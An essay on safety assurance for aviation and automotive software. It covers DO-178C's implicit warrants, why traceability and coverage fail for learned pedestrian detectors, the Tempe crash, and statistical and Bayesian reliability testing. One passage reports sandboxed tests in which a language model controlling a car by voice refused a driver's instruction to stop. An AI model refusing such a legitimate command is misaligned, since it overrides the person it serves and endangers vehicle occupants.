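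The fourth is the most relevant to assurance cases. Holloway and Graydon found warrants "difficult, perhaps often impossible, to discern after the fact". The committee that wrote DO-178C had tried to produce a comprehensive rationale. Its members generally agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but they agreed little on why. They agreed even less on why a given objective applied at one level and not another. Holloway and Graydon believe that if they had guessed at the reasons, disagreements would almost certainly have derailed the project at its first outside review.

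This complicates Rushby's picture of a committee with a generic safety case in mind. Different people may have held different partial cases that happened to support the same list. A defender of the standard could reasonably find this reassuring, because an objective that people support for several independent reasons may still be worth having if one of the reasons is wrong. But anyone who wants to change the method or apply the list to a new kind of system needs to know what each objective contributes, and they can't learn that from the committee's agreement on the list.

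The fifth observation was that the argument's adequacy depends on the details of a project. Holloway and Graydon found the main arguments, together with the confidence arguments, generally adequate in the abstract, but they could not say the same of the supporting arguments. For example, why three objectives are enough to show that the high-level requirements are satisfactory at level D, but not at level C, depends on what the documents contain and how much confidence the application calls for. They think the FAA is wise to approve software only for specific products, and they suggest building an assurance case for a realistic product.

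In *Assurance Cases and Prescriptive Software Safety Certification* (2013), Hawkins, Habli, Kelly and McDermid worked through both approaches for the software of an aircraft wheel-braking system and concluded that the two complement each other. In their view, even a developer who follows a prescriptive standard needs an argument to explain how the evidence supports the safety claims.

This conclusion is plausible, but it rests on a single worked example, which cannot show whether assurance cases reduce accidents or catch more faults. Three of the four authors, Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, already favoured explicit arguments. In 2010 they had described a "large inductive gap" between following a software process and having software of the required integrity, and proposed narrowing it with an explicit argument about the product. A comparison by people who prefer process standards, using the same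 system, would be a useful check.

The sixth observation was that regulators could probably build an entirely case-based alternative to DO-178C's objectives. The FAA was already exploring one.

### The overarching properties

The alternative began at an FAA workshop in December 2015, whose participants set out to generalise the existing objectives for software, hardware and whole systems. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, sets out the three properties that resulted:

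- Intent: the written record of what a product should do is correct and complete with respect to what its stakeholders want, including what the safety assessment and the regulations require.
- Correctness: the product does what the record describes, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the product that the record does not require has no unacceptable impact, meaning that it does not compromise the safety assessment.

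Innocuity covers the surplus code that MC/DC testing can expose. Intent covers the step from what people need to what engineers write down, which DO-178C mostly takes as given. Like DO-178C, the properties depend on a separate process for the safety assessment.

Holloway explains the idea by imagining an oracle that is never wrong. If it confirmed that a product had all three properties, and the properties were sufficient, an approver could accept the product without knowing anything about its development. Since there is no such oracle, approvers still need to know about the process. The conditions attached to the properties require developers to define their process, follow it, and keep every document under configuration management. Holloway also says that the sufficiency of the three properties is an assumption nobody had conclusively demonstrated.

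The working group spent most of 2017 and 2018 trying to write criteria for deciding whether a product has the properties. Case studies from a European research project showed that the criteria were deficient, and the group switched to requiring an explicit argument for each product. *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)* (Wasson and Holloway, 2022) gives guidance on building and judging such arguments. The switch from criteria to arguments is modest evidence that a general checklist cannot easily replace an argument about a particular system, because the group had set out to write criteria and the FAA had chosen the participants in the original workshop to represent a range of views on assurance.

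Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, say that the properties only restate established principles. They list trials of the approach on conventional software, programming tools and machine-learned components. The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) applies it to software at the highest assurance level.

### The unstated warrants

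Rushby's account and the reconstruction together suggest that DO-178C relies on a set of mostly unstated warrants. The committees left no list of them, so some are inferences from how the objectives work. Most are reasonable for conventional aircraft software, and each is specific enough to test whether it holds for a component that learned its behaviour from data.

1. The written requirements cover everything that the software must do, and must avoid doing, for the system to be safe. One missing hazard defeats this warrant, however good the code is.
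2. Engineers can refine each requirement into more detailed ones until a programmer can write code for it, without losing anything on the way.
3. Each part of the code traces back to a requirement. A reviewer can therefore find code that nobody asked for, as well as requirements that nobody implemented.
4. A competent person can read a requirement and the corresponding code and judge whether they match.
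5. The branches in the code correspond to distinctions in the requirements, so structural coverage is a meaningful measure of how much of the intended behaviour the tests have exercised.
6. Inputs that follow the same path through the program get similar treatment, so a few tests of a path are informative about the rest. This can fail even in conventional software, as the example of the 16-bit counter showed.
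7. The program in service is the one that the developers reviewed and tested, and it behaves the same way until somebody makes a recorded change.
8. The new system is similar enough to earlier ones for the committee's experience to apply, and the people using the standard understand what its objectives are for.

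## What changes when behaviour is learned from data?

All of these warrants assume, to some degree, that people wrote the program. A pedestrian detector is a good test of them, because its requirement sounds simple and a wrong output can kill someone. Several warrants still largely hold when behaviour is learned from data, but most of those that connect the requirements to the running code do not.

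### The two lifecycles

*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2021) divides the work on a machine-learned component into data management, model learning, model verification and model deployment. As in a conventional project, the work starts from requirements on the whole system, but developers of a learned component must then acquire data and experiment with it.

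In data management, the team assembles the labelled street photographs for training and testing. Developers can add altered or artificial pictures to cover rare situations, such as snow at night. The nearest conventional equivalent is writing requirements, because questions that a requirement would otherwise have to answer are settled through labelling. For example, whoever writes the labelling instructions decides whether a child on a scooter counts as a pedestrian, and if the instructions do not cover the case, the labeller decides.

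Model learning takes the place of coding. Developers choose a type of model, the settings of the training procedure and a loss function, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels. Suppose the detector gives each region of a picture a probability p of containing a pedestrian. A common loss function is:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ [ y × log(p) + (1 − y) × log(1 − p) ]

Here y is 1 if the labeller marked a pedestrian in the region and 0 otherwise, and N is the number of regions. Training adjusts the model's numerical weights to make this average small. The developers decide only how to count the detector's errors, and never write down what it should do about a particular pedestrian.

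High average accuracy can hide a dangerous error. If 10 of 100,000 labelled regions show a person pushing a bicycle, a detector that misses all 10 and gets everything else right is 99.99 per cent accurate on its training data. Developers can give rare cases extra weight, but only those they have thought of.

In model verification, developers run the detector on the test data. If it makes too many errors, they collect more data or train it again. They have no faulty line of code to find and correct, as a conventional programmer usually does when a test fails. The word "validation" can also mislead an auditor. Ashmore and colleagues point out that in machine learning it means the frequent checks developers make during training, whereas software engineers use it for an independent assessment of whether a system meets its users' needs.

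In deployment, engineers connect the detector to conventional software, monitor it and update it. They may use pictures from the road in the next round of training.

Developers can record all of this as carefully as an aircraft supplier records a code review, but even a complete record would not show why doing these activities well produces a detector that finds pedestrians.

### Requirements that are partly examples

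In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) examined the road-vehicle functional safety standard's assumption that written requirements are complete. They found that it holds at the top level. "Identify pedestrians" is a complete requirement, and engineers can trace it to the hazard of hitting a pedestrian.

The difficulty arises at the next level of detail, where someone must specify what a pedestrian looks like. Spanfelner and colleagues argued in 2012 that such functions may be impossible to specify. Salay and colleagues add that human categories seem to rest partly on examples, so rules alone may never capture them. Partial rules are still useful. For example, if no pedestrian is more than nine feet tall, developers can use that fact to reject some false detections, but it will not help the detector find a pedestrian it has missed.

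Aviation has the same problem, because nobody can describe in words every way a runway may look through different sensors and in different weather and light (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021, *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*). Developers instead use millions of images and, in the survey's words, are "betting" that the data will complete the requirements. They must then describe the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work, and show that the images represent it.

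A reviewer can do part of this job in a familiar way. Developers can write requirements for the data, such as a minimum number of pedestrians at night, and check the photographs against them. This can confirm whether the data meet the requirements, but not that the requirements cover everything that matters.

### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the automated driving system did not account for jaywalking pedestrians. The system could classify an object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other", but it never classified her as a pedestrian.

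Radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system reported no faults during the trip. Over the next few seconds, her classification changed repeatedly between vehicle, other and bicycle. Each time it changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing. It treated "other" objects as stationary, and at times predicted that she would continue along the next lane as a vehicle or bicycle would.

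The system detected an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to prevent it within the braking limits its engineers had set. It then delayed braking for one second, as they had designed it to do because they were concerned about false alarms. The design relied on the operator in such an emergency, but she had been looking down while her phone streamed a television programme.

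Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them. After the crash, engineers changed the software so that it could predict a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk and would keep an object's past positions after reclassifying it. In Uber's simulation, the revised software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and prevented the crash.

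The Uber crash illustrates a gap in what the system was built to recognise. Checking the software against its design would not have revealed the gap, because the design had it too. However, Uber lacked a mature safety process, so the crash does not show that compliance with one can fail. Its automated driving group had no safety division, no manager responsible solely for assessing the risk of road tests, and no formal safety plan. A competent hazard analysis might well have caught the gap. The crash also tells us little about machine learning in particular, since engineers could leave the same gap in ordinary code.

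### From requirement to weight

A trained detector is a very long arithmetic expression. As Vidot and colleagues explain, engineers cannot trace its weights to requirements the way they trace lines of code. Any single weight may affect the output for almost any picture, so nobody can say which requirement it implements.

Without this trace, a reviewer cannot point to the code that implements a requirement, or find behaviour that nobody asked for. If most of the pedestrians in the training photographs were on marked crossings, the detector might come to depend partly on the painted stripes, and there would be no line of code about stripes for a reviewer to question. Developers can still trace a requirement for night-time detection to the night photographs they used to train the detector and to a test result, but only the test result is evidence of what the detector learned.

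Reviewers can also read the training program, the labelling instructions and a sample of the labels, but reading the weights is much less useful. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, describe learned models as largely opaque and say that engineers cannot determine by inspection or formal methods whether a model meets its safety requirements.

In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) are a little more optimistic. They think engineers could in principle state and prove useful properties of some learned components, such as those that plan a route. They doubt this is possible for some vision components, at least for the properties that matter to a vehicle's safety.

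For a picture x, the detector outputs a label f(x). Mathematicians can sometimes prove that f(x′) = f(x) for every picture x′ that differs from x by no more than a small amount in each pixel. This property is called pointwise robustness. A safety engineer, however, wants to know that f(x) = "pedestrian" for every picture x that shows a pedestrian. Proving that would require a mathematical definition of all such pictures, which developers lack. If they had one, they would have little need to train a detector. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that pointwise robustness does not support a claim that the whole system is robust.

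### Coverage and similar inputs

Structural coverage becomes nearly meaningless. The usual model for this job is a neural network, which typically applies the same sequence of multiplications and additions to every picture. Most of its decisions have the form "if this value is negative, replace it with zero", and a single photograph will usually produce both outcomes many times. One test could therefore exercise nearly every statement and decision in the code that runs the network, even if the weights were random numbers.

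Salay and colleagues suggest measuring coverage of the data instead. Developers would list the kinds of situation that matter and check how many of them appear in the training and test sets. This is a reasonable substitute, but like the data requirements, it depends on how complete the list is.

Every picture also follows the same path through the detector, so a shared path is no longer evidence that the detector will treat two pictures similarly. Pictures that look alike to a person can get different outputs. Vidot and colleagues made this one of the two main subjects of their survey, because small changes to an input can make a learned component unreliable even inside its operational design domain. If the detector passes a test with one pedestrian in a dark coat, that is therefore weaker evidence that it will detect the next one than a successful pedal press was that the brake controller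 would respond correctly to the next press.

One advantage of the uniform arithmetic is that a network of fixed size does about the same amount of work on every picture, so its response time may be easier to bound than that of a program with many branches.

### Retraining and drift

Configuration control works as well on weights as on code. If developers freeze the detector before installing it, they can show that the version in the car is the one they tested. They could not show this for a component that kept learning on the road. Vidot and colleagues limit their survey to components trained before installation.

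The effects of a change are harder to trace in a learned component. An engineer who corrects one mode of a brake controller can usually work out which other parts the correction affects, but if developers add 500 photographs of people pushing bicycles and retrain a pedestrian detector, every weight may change. Salay and colleagues explain that training can reach any of several solutions, so even the same photographs may produce a different model on a second run. Two such models can behave similarly but have very different internal structures, which makes it hard to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment. Salay and colleagues argue this from how training works and did not measure how much behaviour changes in practice.

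Suppose a pedestrian detector missed 200 of 10,000 test pedestrians and, after retraining, misses 150. The new version is better overall, but 40 of its 150 misses might be people whom the old version found. Developers can find those 40 by rerunning the whole test set, but this won't reveal new misses among pedestrians outside it. The old version's good record on the road is therefore only weak evidence that the new version will perform well there.

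An unchanged detector can also become less reliable as the streets change. A detector trained before rental scooters became common may handle their riders badly. Skoglund and colleagues say that developers must monitor a component in service to check that the assumptions they made during training still hold. The assumptions behind conventional software can also stop being true, as the Ariane 5 loss showed. But an engineer could have written down the assumption about Ariane 4's flight path, whereas a detector's assumptions are implicit in its training photographs, and its developers may not know they have made them.

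Developers of learned components have much less experience to draw on than aviation's standards committees had. Bloomfield and colleagues found that some newcomers to autonomous vehicles understand machine learning but not classical safety engineering, while some established firms know safety engineering but don't understand the problems that autonomy brings.

| Warrant | Why it held for written code | What happens to it for a learned pedestrian detector |
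| --- | --- | --- |
| The written requirements cover everything safety demands | Engineers could describe the functions and hazards in words | Weakened: the top-level requirement can still be complete, but examples carry much of the detail |
| Engineers can refine requirements until a programmer can code them | Each refinement was a more detailed description of behaviour | Broken: refinement stops at partial rules and requirements for the data |
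| Each part of the code traces to a requirement | A programmer wrote each part for a reason | Broken for the weights: developers can trace requirements only to data and tests |
| A competent person can compare a requirement with the code | People can read source code | Broken for the weights, but holds for the training program and surrounding software |
| Structural coverage measures how much intended behaviour the tests exercise | Branches in the code matched distinctions in the requirements | Broken: one photograph can cover nearly all the code |
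| Inputs on the same path get similar treatment | Programmers usually gave a path to inputs that needed the same treatment | Broken: all pictures take the same path |
| The program in service is the tested one and behaves the same until a recorded change | Version records identified it, and engineers could limit the effects of a change | Survives if developers freeze the weights, but retraining can change behaviour anywhere and the streets can drift away from the data |
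| Earlier experience applies, and people understand the objectives | Aircraft changed slowly, and experienced firms built them | Weak at present, but could recover as experience accumulates |

### How much of ISO 26262 carried over

Salay and colleagues also tried to count how much of ISO 26262, a conventional standard, still applied. The standard has four integrity levels for vehicle functions, from A to D (the most demanding). Its software part lists 75 development techniques, with a strength of recommendation for each one at each level. Of these techniques, 34 apply to individual software units and the rest to the architecture that connects them.

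They sorted the 34 unit-level techniques into three groups:

- Techniques that apply unchanged. Most of these ignore how a unit works inside, such as testing values at the edges of an allowed range. Fault injection also qualifies, because engineers can break a network's connections or change its weights at random and observe the result.
- Techniques that need adapting. In a walk-through, for example, a programmer leads colleagues through the code, which is not directly possible with a neural network.
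- Techniques that do not apply. An example is the rule against using one variable name for several purposes, which has no equivalent in a trained model.

About 40 per cent of the 34 techniques did not apply. Many of the most strongly recommended techniques applied unchanged, but mainly at the lower integrity levels, where less is at stake.

Salay and colleagues assumed in their analysis that developers would use machine learning only inside units and connect the units with ordinary code. On that assumption, the architectural techniques still apply, and about a fifth of all 75 techniques are lost. The assumption fails if a developer trains a single network to turn camera images directly into steering commands, because such a network has no separate units in the conventional sense. They recommended that the standard not encourage this design.

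The 40 per cent figure does not measure lost safety, because it gives a rule about variable names the same weight as a major form of testing and depends on three researchers' judgement about what counts as adapting a technique. The naming rule exists to help people understand a program and find its faults, and the harm comes from losing that understanding rather than the rule itself. Salay and colleagues therefore proposed that standards define techniques by their intent.

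The analysis covered the 2011 edition and is now dated. A year after the analysis appeared, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) went through the software part requirement by requirement, adapted each one to components trained on labelled examples, and proposed new requirements to fill gaps. In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. It extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, a companion standard for functions that can be unsafe even when nothing malfunctions. The additions include a lifecycle for data sets, guidance on retraining and re-approval, and a gap analysis of ISO 26262 for machine learning. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), safety work focuses less on the implementation and more on the data and tools.

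The ISO specification *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) concentrates on principles for building an assurance argument for each project, rather than simply replacing the lost techniques with new ones. Standards committees usually write lists of requirements, but the introduction says that applications are too varied, and the technology is changing too quickly, for detailed process or product requirements that would make the remaining risk acceptably low.

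### Models that somebody else trained

The detector's developer can at least see its own data and training records, but a firm that builds on a large language model often can't see the data or training records behind it. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) examines proposals to use such models to control cars. In these systems, the model acts as an agent, meaning that its output leads to actions as well as text. AI companies train the models for general use, and the carmaker has no control over the training data or training decisions.

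This removes most of the process evidence that was available for the pedestrian detector. The carmaker cannot check the training data against its own requirements, review the labelling or examine the loss function. It can test the model and keep records of deployment, but these cover only the later part of the lifecycle. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the carmaker also depends on the supplier to tell it when the model changes.

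Further training by the carmaker may not be a safe remedy. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Qi and colleagues that additional training on apparently harmless data can have unintended effects on a language model. The carmaker can also give the model written instructions about how to behave, which resemble requirements, but writing them gives the carmaker no reason to believe that the model will follow them.

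The researchers tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Opus 4.5 in Talk2Drive, an open-source system for controlling a car by voice. Software transcribes the driver's words, a language model interprets them, and the system converts the result into a command that operates the vehicle. Each model received 30 spoken commands, ten each for highways, intersections and parking.

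Some outputs arrived in less than 0.1 seconds, but some of the models that do better on other tasks took many seconds. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 14 metres each second. Feakins and colleagues also found consistent errors in the driving instructions, and one model refused an instruction to stop. These were sandboxed tests of an experimental system, and they present the results as evidence that such failures exist, not of how often they would happen on the road. The AI companies have already released newer models, so the delays may soon be out of date, but a faster model would still come without records that the carmaker could use to assure it.

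A supplier could help by handing over its training records, but even complete records might contain little about driving because its engineers were building a general-purpose tool. The carmaker would still have to explain why work done for another purpose supports a claim about its vehicle.

### What carries over

A defender of process standards could accept all this and reply that the problem is confined to the inside of the component. Engineers must still work out how the vehicle could hurt someone, control versions, and have the work checked independently. Much of the evidence supports this reply. Salay and colleagues argue that a fault in a learned component can only raise its error rate. The resulting failures are wrong outputs for some inputs, as in most software, so the existing methods of failure analysis apply. ISO leaves hazard analysis to the older vehicle standards. Skoglund and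 colleagues likewise keep the complete vehicle function and all its conventional parts under ISO 26262, and apply the newer specification only to the AI system and its models.

The software used to build a detector also needs conventional discipline. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that training relies on a complex chain of libraries and tools, often written in Python, and that faults in these can affect the finished component. The Tempe crash also supports the case for conventional discipline. Uber's system had switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking during automated driving. In a Volvo simulation that assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement.

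Hazard analysis for learned components has more to cover, because drivers who trust an assistance system too much may stop watching the road, and people can then be hurt without any malfunction. For this reason, Salay and colleagues wanted ISO 26262 to widen its definition of a hazard. There is also a gap in how safety targets are set for the learned component. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the vehicle into measurable targets for the component, such as error rates. The paper says that no one has done this for cars that drive themselves in some conditions but still need a driver to take over on request.

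Engineers often try to limit the harm a learned component can do by adding a simpler conventional monitor that can override it. Skoglund and colleagues describe one for an electric car's battery. A learned model estimates the remaining charge, and the monitor uses voltage and temperature to block estimates that could lead to dangerous overheating. They warn that unless the monitor can intervene in every failure mode, safety will still depend partly on the learned component. It does in their example, because an estimate can be wrong but still within the valid range.

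A pedestrian detector is harder to contain because a monitor that could reliably tell when it had missed someone would itself have to detect pedestrians. Developers could use two detectors with different models and training data, as Salay and colleagues suggest. If each missed one pedestrian in 1,000 and their errors were independent, both would miss the same person only once in a million. But if both had trouble with dark clothing, that rate could be much closer to one in 1,000. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend this kind of diversity but warn against assuming that failures are independent.

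Most of the conventional activities are still needed, but they do not provide evidence that a learned component meets its requirements. The argument that Holloway and Graydon reconstructed includes a claim that the executable code satisfactorily refines its requirements. Traceability, code review and structural coverage give confidence in that claim for conventional code, but not for a set of weights. Hazard analysis can set a limit on how often a pedestrian detector may miss someone, configuration control can establish which detector is in the car, and an independent reviewer can confirm that the developers did the work they recorded. None of these activities gives a reason to believe that the detector stays within the limit.

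## Can testing supply the confidence that process no longer gives?

If the development records give no reason to trust a pedestrian detector, its developer could instead count how many pedestrians it misses. People crossing the road care how often it fails, not how its developers chose the loss function. A test measures those failures directly, without requiring anyone to understand the weights.

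Reliability researchers largely accept that arguments about learned components must now rely on measurements from testing. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) say that because autonomous vehicles rely on machine learning, arguments for their safety necessarily depend on test driving, first in simulation and then on real roads. It is harder to say whether measured performance is enough by itself.

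### Failures that are common enough to count

Testing can supply nearly enough confidence where failures are common. Suppose a detector misses 20 of 10,000 pedestrians in a test that resembles its intended use. With 95 per cent confidence, the true rate is between about 12 and 31 misses per 10,000. The detector passes if the vehicle's design can tolerate 50 misses per 10,000 and fails if it can tolerate only 10. The test settles this more clearly than any review of the training records could.

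Measurement works even better when every input shows how large the error is. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2023), in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, study a neural network that helps an unmanned aircraft taxi. The network uses pictures from a wing-mounted camera to estimate how far the nose wheel is from the centreline. Engineers can compare each estimate with the true distance, so they learn from every picture without waiting for the aircraft to leave the runway. Asaadi and colleagues use Gaussian process regression, a statistical method, to model the error in these estimates and the uncertainty of that model. An error counts as a failure only if it exceeds a set bound.

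### Failures that should almost never happen

The difficulty begins when the acceptable failure rate is so low that a good system should get through the whole test without failing. Suppose a component fails with probability p on each demand, meaning each occasion on which it has to act, and that the demands are independent. The chance of n demands in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below p, a tester chooses n so that a component no better than p would pass only 5 per cent of the time:

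(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The top of this fraction is almost exactly −3, and for small p the bottom is close to −p, so:

n ≈ 3/p

In this rule, "confidence" means how often the test would catch a bad component, not the probability that the particular component being tested is good.

The rule is practical for modest targets. Demonstrating a limit of one failure in 1,000 demands takes about 3,000 demands without failure, which is feasible for a reactor's emergency shutdown system. According to Daniels and Tudor, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at the standard's top integrity level, although very high reliability is, according to another part of the standard, very difficult to demonstrate this way.

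Showing by testing alone that a system meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would take about 3 billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 10,000 years to fly that long. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, called such requirements ultra-high because no feasible amount of failure-free testing can show by itself that a system meets them. Aviation regulators rely on the development process instead. According to Bishop and colleagues, Britain's nuclear regulator asks for both evidence of excellent development work and independent measures that include statistical testing.

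Road deaths fall between these cases. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to show that they were at least as safe as American drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which the vehicles would have to drive without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

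The rule would also often fail vehicles that are at least as safe as a human driver. A vehicle exactly as safe would average three deaths over that distance and would pass one time in 20. A vehicle twice as safe would pass about 22 per cent of the time, and one ten times as safe about 74 per cent. A failed test therefore doesn't show that a vehicle is worse than a human driver.

### What fleet mileage can support

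*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports that by 2020 Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads and simulated more than 10 billion. If none of the 20 million road miles had involved a death, the rule would support a limit of 15 deaths per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate. Annual mileage was rising, and more miles without a death would lower the limit, to 3 deaths per 100 million miles after 100 million miles and to 1 after 300 million.

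The same mileage gives much stronger evidence about minor crashes. Suppose human drivers had a certain kind of minor crash once in 500,000 miles. Over 20 million miles they would have about 40, and a fleet that had only 20 on comparable roads would very probably be better at avoiding them. But inferring fewer deaths from fewer minor crashes requires a further argument, because a cautious vehicle might avoid most low-speed crashes and still, in rare cases, fail to detect a person pushing a bicycle.

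Developers may also consider other substitutes, such as how often a human driver has to take over. Zhao and colleagues consider the trend in these takeovers useful for planning but not suitable for safety claims. Bishop and colleagues say a major concern is how near misses and takeovers relate to actual accidents. Miles driven with a person ready to take the wheel also measure the person and the software together, which matters if the developer plans to remove the person.

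### How prior confidence reduces the testing

If engineers have good reason to think that a program contains no dangerous faults before they test it, a modest run of successful tests should justify more confidence than the 3/p rule gives. Bayesian inference can take into account what they already know, because it starts from a prior probability and updates it as evidence arrives. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, used it to combine evidence that software is free of faults with evidence about how often it fails.

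Let t be the probability, before testing, that a program has no fault that could cause the failure in question. If it has such a fault, it fails with some unknown probability q on each demand. After n demands without failure, the chance that it fails on the next one is:

(1 − t) q (1 − q)ⁿ / [t + (1 − t)(1 − q)ⁿ]

Since nobody knows q, a cautious assessor looks for the worst value. A large q would almost certainly have produced a failure already, and a tiny q does little harm. The product q(1 − q)ⁿ is largest at q = 1/(n + 1), where it is about 1/(e(n + 1)), with e ≈ 2.718. Dropping the second term from the denominator can only make the answer larger, so the chance of failure on the next demand is at most about:

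(1 − t) / (t e (n + 1))

With t = 0.9 and 10,000 demands without failure, this is about 4 in a million. For the same 10,000 demands, the 3/p rule gives 3 in 10,000.

The two results are different quantities, however. The 4 in a million is an expected value, averaged over the possibilities that the program is perfect and that it is faulty, not a 95 per cent bound. Suppose the program, if faulty, would fail 10 times in a million demands. After the 10,000 successes there is still about a 9 per cent chance that it is faulty. The expected failure probability is then below one in a million, but the assessor can be only 91 per cent confident that the true failure probability is below 4 in a million. Zhao and colleagues warn against using the worst case for one quantity to calculate the other, because the resulting errors are always optimistic.

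For written code, process evidence can support t, because careful development makes perfect software more likely. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, propose this as an explanation of how aviation certification actually works. The chance that the software survives n demands is then:

t + (1 − t)(1 − q)ⁿ

The first term doesn't shrink as n grows, which matters for an aircraft type that may make 100 million flights or more after perhaps 1,000 test flights. But if the software does have a fault, those test flights are too few to give much protection over the type's whole life. Rushby and colleagues suggest that certifiers in effect need confidence only for the first six months or so with a small fleet, and can then use that experience to justify the next six months with a larger one.

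The account is plausible, but in 2014 it was still a hypothesis. To find values for t, Rushby and colleagues proposed asking certifiers, for example, how many of 100 systems that had met a given group of DO-178C objectives might ever fail because of flawed low-level requirements. They also proposed counting the systems in service that had never failed in this way. An error in t has a large effect on the limit. If the right value in the example were 0.5 instead of 0.9, the limit would rise from 4 to about 37 in a million.

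### Conservative Bayesian inference

The calculation with t is a simple example of conservative Bayesian inference. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate. Assessors seldom have grounds for that much detail, and they often choose a curve because it looks reasonable or makes the mathematics easy. When a test produces no failures, the shape of that curve can largely determine the answer.

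In the conservative version, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 80 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. The mathematician then finds the prior distribution that fits this statement and gives the least favourable result. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) is an early work on claims that an expert makes with a stated confidence. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a general solution for predicting future operation without failure. The worst-case prior usually puts all its probability on a few isolated failure rates, which no sensible person would believe. It shows how bad things could be without contradicting the assessor's beliefs, but Salako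 and Muhammad explain that it isn't meant to represent those beliefs.

### A component that is sure to err

The calculation with t does not work for a learned classifier. Its developers expect it to make mistakes, so t, the probability that it will never make one, is practically zero. If t is exactly zero, the formula gives no limit, however long the test. An assessor could use a small value such as 0.001, but would then have to argue that one in 1,000 such detectors never misses anybody.

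The survival formula also loses its first term. Suppose a learned driving system has a fatal failure once in 100 million miles. It has about a 90 per cent chance of driving 10 million miles without one, but almost no chance of driving a billion. Bishop and colleagues therefore propose claims about limited periods, for example that a fleet has a 90 per cent chance of causing no accident in the next year. Safe operation extends the period such a claim can cover, but adding vehicles shortens it. This is a sound way to manage a cautious launch, and it should be easier for a self-driving truck in a mine than for a car sold to millions of people.

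To get the benefit of prior confidence, the developer must replace "this component never fails" with a weaker claim. Zhao and colleagues use the claim that the vehicle has met an engineering goal. In their example the goal, ε, is a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. The assessor believes with probability θ that the vehicle has achieved it, and wants 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is no worse than the human rate, p. In the worst case, a vehicle that met the goal only just met it, and one that missed the goal is only just worse than a human driver, which makes the two as hard as possible to tell apart. The number of fatality-free miles needed is then approximately:

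n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

The 19 comes from the odds of 95 to 5. Zhao and colleagues give the results for 10 and 90 per cent, and the other two follow from the formula.

| Confidence before the test that the vehicle meets the goal | Fatality-free miles needed |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

An assessor who starts at even odds needs about as many miles as Kalra and Paddock calculated. One who starts at 95 per cent needs no road test, because the prior belief already meets the criterion. The reductions in mileage in this table come entirely from the argument for θ, so an unsupported θ would hide the missing evidence. No number of miles can support a claim that the rate is below ε, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates that low.

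Deaths during the test can reverse the conservative method's advantage over the classical one. Zhao and colleagues consider a claim, made after 43 deaths, that vehicles are 20 per cent safer than human drivers. The classical method requires about 5 billion miles of driving to support the claim, while the conservative method, with θ at 90 per cent, requires about 79 billion.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that θ for a learned system might be supported by simulation, and by verification of a simple safety subsystem that can stop the car without machine learning. Developers could check such a subsystem by conventional methods, so process evidence would count again. Bishop and colleagues are less hopeful, because nobody can estimate how well such a monitor works without considering the particular vehicle it monitors. In heavy rain, for example, the monitor and the driving system may fail together.

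Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, try to get the prior from the classifier. They estimate how often it errs on small variations of an input, and combine these estimates with the operational profile, a description of how often each kind of input occurs in use. This gives the probability that the classifier will misclassify a random input, which is closer to what a safety engineer needs than a proof about a single input, but calculating it depends on knowing the profile.

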